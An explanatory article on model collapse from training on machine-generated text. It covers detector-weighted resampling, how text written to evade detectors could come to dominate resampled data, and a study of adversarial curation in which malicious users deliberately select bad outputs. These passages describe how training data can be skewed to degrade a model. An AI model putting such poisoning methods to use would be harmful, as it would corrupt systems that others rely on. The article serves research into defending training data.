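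A high diversity score alone can be misleading. When GPT-2 sampled from its full probabilities, text from its last generation scored higher than human writing on diversity, but its score for resemblance to human text, measured separately, had fallen from 90 to 7 out of 100. The model rarely repeated itself because much of what it wrote was incoherent.

### Using a detector to choose the training data

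Drayson and colleagues then mixed human text back in and asked whether a detector could protect the models when nobody knew which texts were human. They trained a classifier on MAGE's collection of human and machine text. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.986 on text similar to its training data and 0.943 on a harder test with unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4.

They did not discard the texts that the detector flagged. They drew a new training set at random from the pool, with each text's chance of selection in proportion to

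(1 − q)^7.5

where q is the detector's probability that the text is machine-made. The large exponent compensates for the detector's tendency to call too many texts machine-made. A text with a q of 0.1 is about 80 times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 0.5. The new set was one and a half times the size of the pool, and no text could appear in it more than ten times.

The next table covers a pool of equal parts human text, machine text from the latest generation and machine text from earlier generations. For each model, Drayson and colleagues tested the 50-word method and a random method that had caused severe collapse.

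| Model and method | Perplexity at the start | After ten generations, whole pool | After ten generations, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 most likely words | 29.3 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, full probabilities | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, 50 most likely words | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature of 0.9 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Resampling removed most of the remaining damage and raised SmolLM2's diversity at a temperature of 0.9 from 71.2 to 79.6. But most of the protection came from the human text. With the 50-word method, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 48.4 without human continuations, compared with 31.3 when a third of the pool was human and nobody used a detector.

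When human and machine text were present in equal amounts, resampling gave better results than training on the human text alone. Some of the machine text was therefore useful, and removing all of it with a perfect detector would have made the model slightly worse.

Drayson and colleagues trained existing models further rather than starting from scratch. Their two models are also tiny by current standards, with 117 million and 360 million parameters, so the size of the benefit may not be the same for a large model.

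### How evasive text could defeat the remedy

The machine text in this experiment was easy for a detector to recognise, and without resampling it became easier over the generations. But resampling would favour machine text that evades the detector, because the formula favours whatever the detector scores as most human.

Suppose a pool holds 500 human texts, 400 ordinary machine texts and 100 evasive ones. The detector gives the human texts a q of 0.3, the ordinary machine texts 0.9 and the evasive texts 0.1. Resampling would remove nearly all the ordinary machine text but raise the evasive share from 10% to about 57%. Each evasive text would appear between eight and nine times on average, within the limit of ten. If the detector gave evasive and human texts the same q, the evasive share would rise only to about 17%.

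These scores are invented, but a detector can rate text written to evade detection as more human than human writing, as Binoculars did with the output of Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser. A simple filter would add one copy of each such text to the training data, while resampling can add several.

The resulting model would not necessarily be worse. Drayson et al., Shumailov et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. tested only ordinary machine text. Researchers could test the question directly by training identical models on three versions of the same documents (human, ordinary machine and evasive), one version per model. They would then compare the models' factual accuracy, variety and ability to predict new human writing. A fourth version, with ordinary paraphrases, would show how much of any damage came from rewriting in general.

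### Selection over several generations

A filter that changes the mix of texts slightly in one generation can change it greatly over several. Suppose a model writes two types of text equally often, and a detector passes 80% of one type and 20% of the other. If the next model reproduces the surviving mix exactly, it writes the favoured type four times as often as the other. The ratio rises to 16 to 1 after a second round of the same selection and 64 to 1 after a third.

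Both types of text could be equally accurate, so a fact-checker might see no change even if one type almost disappeared. If a filter passes 80% of one type and 20% of the other, three rounds have the same effect on the mix as a single filter with those rates cubed, which would pass 51% of the first type and 0.8% of the second.

Fresh human text limits the effect. The table shows the favoured type's share when all the training text comes from the model, and when half is human text that contains both types in equal amounts and doesn't go through the detector.

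| Round of selection | Model output only | Half fresh human text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 70% |

With the human text, the share settles at about 70%. The bias remains, but the less favoured type survives. Selection would be less consistent on the real web, because developers use different filters and replace them over time.

### When someone selects against quality

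Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a case in which some of the people selecting the training data are hostile. Many services let users choose among several outputs, and a developer can train the next model on the chosen outputs. A competitor could recruit people to choose bad ones.

In their model, r(x) measures how much ordinary users like an output x, and they choose it with a probability proportional to e^r(x). A share φ of the users are malicious and choose by a different score, s(x). If p(x) is the current model's probability of producing x and users choose from a very large number of outputs, the next model produces x with probability

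p(x) × [(1 − φ) × e^r(x) / average of e^r + φ × e^s(x) / average of e^s]

The result depends on the covariance between e^r and e^s, which is positive if malicious users tend to favour outputs that ordinary users also like, and negative if they tend to favour outputs that ordinary users dislike. If the covariance is zero or positive, the average of e^r keeps rising towards its maximum, and the model ends up giving ordinary users what they want. If it is negative, Wei and Zhang cannot guarantee this.

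Suppose half of the outputs are good. Ordinary users choose a good output over a bad one at odds of 3 to 1, and malicious users do the reverse, so the covariance is negative. By the formula, the model still ends up producing only good outputs if a quarter of the users or fewer are malicious. The share of good outputs settles at 70% if 40% of users are malicious, and stays at 50% if half are.

Adding real data may not be enough to solve the problem. Let λ be the weight of the selected outputs relative to real data, so λ is 1 if they count equally and 9 if real data makes up a tenth. Wei and Zhang proved that the average of e^r never falls below

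its average in the real data + φ × (1 + λ) × the lowest covariance in any round

If the covariance is negative, this lower limit is below the real data's average. The result then no longer rules out a model worse than the data it started from, though it doesn't prove the model will be worse. More real data makes λ smaller and brings the limit closer to the real average.

The same reasoning applies to detectors, even if nobody is malicious. When a dataset builder keeps the texts that a detector rates as most human, the collection's average accuracy rises if accuracy and the detector's rating are positively correlated, falls if they are negatively correlated, and doesn't change if they are unrelated.

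The sign of the covariance is unknown for humanized text. Wang and colleagues' audit found no reliable link between evading detectors and altering details, but it compared whole tools, and the covariance is across individual texts.

### Training on checked output

A builder could also select text by whether its content is correct. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied when this improves a model that trains on its own output. Their mathematical case is again linear regression. A model learns from a limited set of real data and then generates new examples. A verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted examples.

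The verifier accepts examples that are close enough to its own estimate of the correct answer. Rejecting the rest removes some of the random error the first model picked up from its small sample. But if the verifier's estimate is wrong, the accepted examples are biased in the same direction. One round improves the model when the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and enough accepted examples.

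Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges on the verifier's answer, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. For example, if the true value is 10, the verifier's answer is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 11, the estimate approaches 11.

| Round | Poor starting model | Its error | Good starting model | Its error |
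|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 4 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 11.75 | 1.75 | 10.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 11.375 | 1.375 | 10.825 | 0.825 |
| Long run | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The poor model improves each round until it levels off. The good model improves once and then gets worse, because it was already closer to the truth than the verifier. A stricter verifier makes both models converge faster but doesn't change where they end up.

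Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in an image generator that started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the verifier kept the 10% of new pictures of each digit that it rated most likely to be real. With the strongest verifier, the generator's FID, a standard measure of distance from real pictures, fell to 21.2. A generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures scored 17.6. Without a verifier, the pictures degraded severely. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

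This verifier was a discriminator, so in effect the generator improved by training on output that a detector had passed. The strongest discriminator had been trained on 120 times as many real pictures as the initial generator, so it could supply information that the generator lacked. A commercial text detector, by contrast, may be far worse than a chatbot at judging whether a date is right. The discriminator also tended to reject kinds of picture that were difficult for the generator, which limited variety.

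In a language test, a small model wrote summaries of news articles, and Yi and colleagues kept those that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Performance rose for several rounds of training and then levelled off. Without this selection, performance fluctuated around its starting level. The human summaries supplied the information for the selection, so the method depended on a trusted collection of human writing.

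Stricter checking can make a model less accurate. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) gave the verifier exact knowledge of the true relationship and varied how much error it would accept. A tighter limit makes the accepted examples more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training updated only some of the model's coefficients, as many methods do to save computation, the model's error fell and then rose as the limit tightened.

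Some randomness in the generated answers also helped. If a model's answers hardly vary, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, so the model learns little from them. More variation occasionally produces a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, but too much makes the results worse. When training updated every coefficient and the limit was tight relative to this variation, the effect of the first model's error shrank by a constant factor each round.

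For evasive text, checking content has an advantage over checking origin, because rewriting an article to look human doesn't correct a wrong date. A verifier with a reliable source for the date in the home insurance article could reject the article whatever its detector score. But it would not detect a false byline, or that a thousand other articles followed the same outline. Most web pages also make claims that no reference work covers, so a builder would often have to rely on a language model's judgement. Yi and colleagues' result suggests that if developers trained generation after generation of models on text approved by the same judge, the models would come to make the judge's mistakes.
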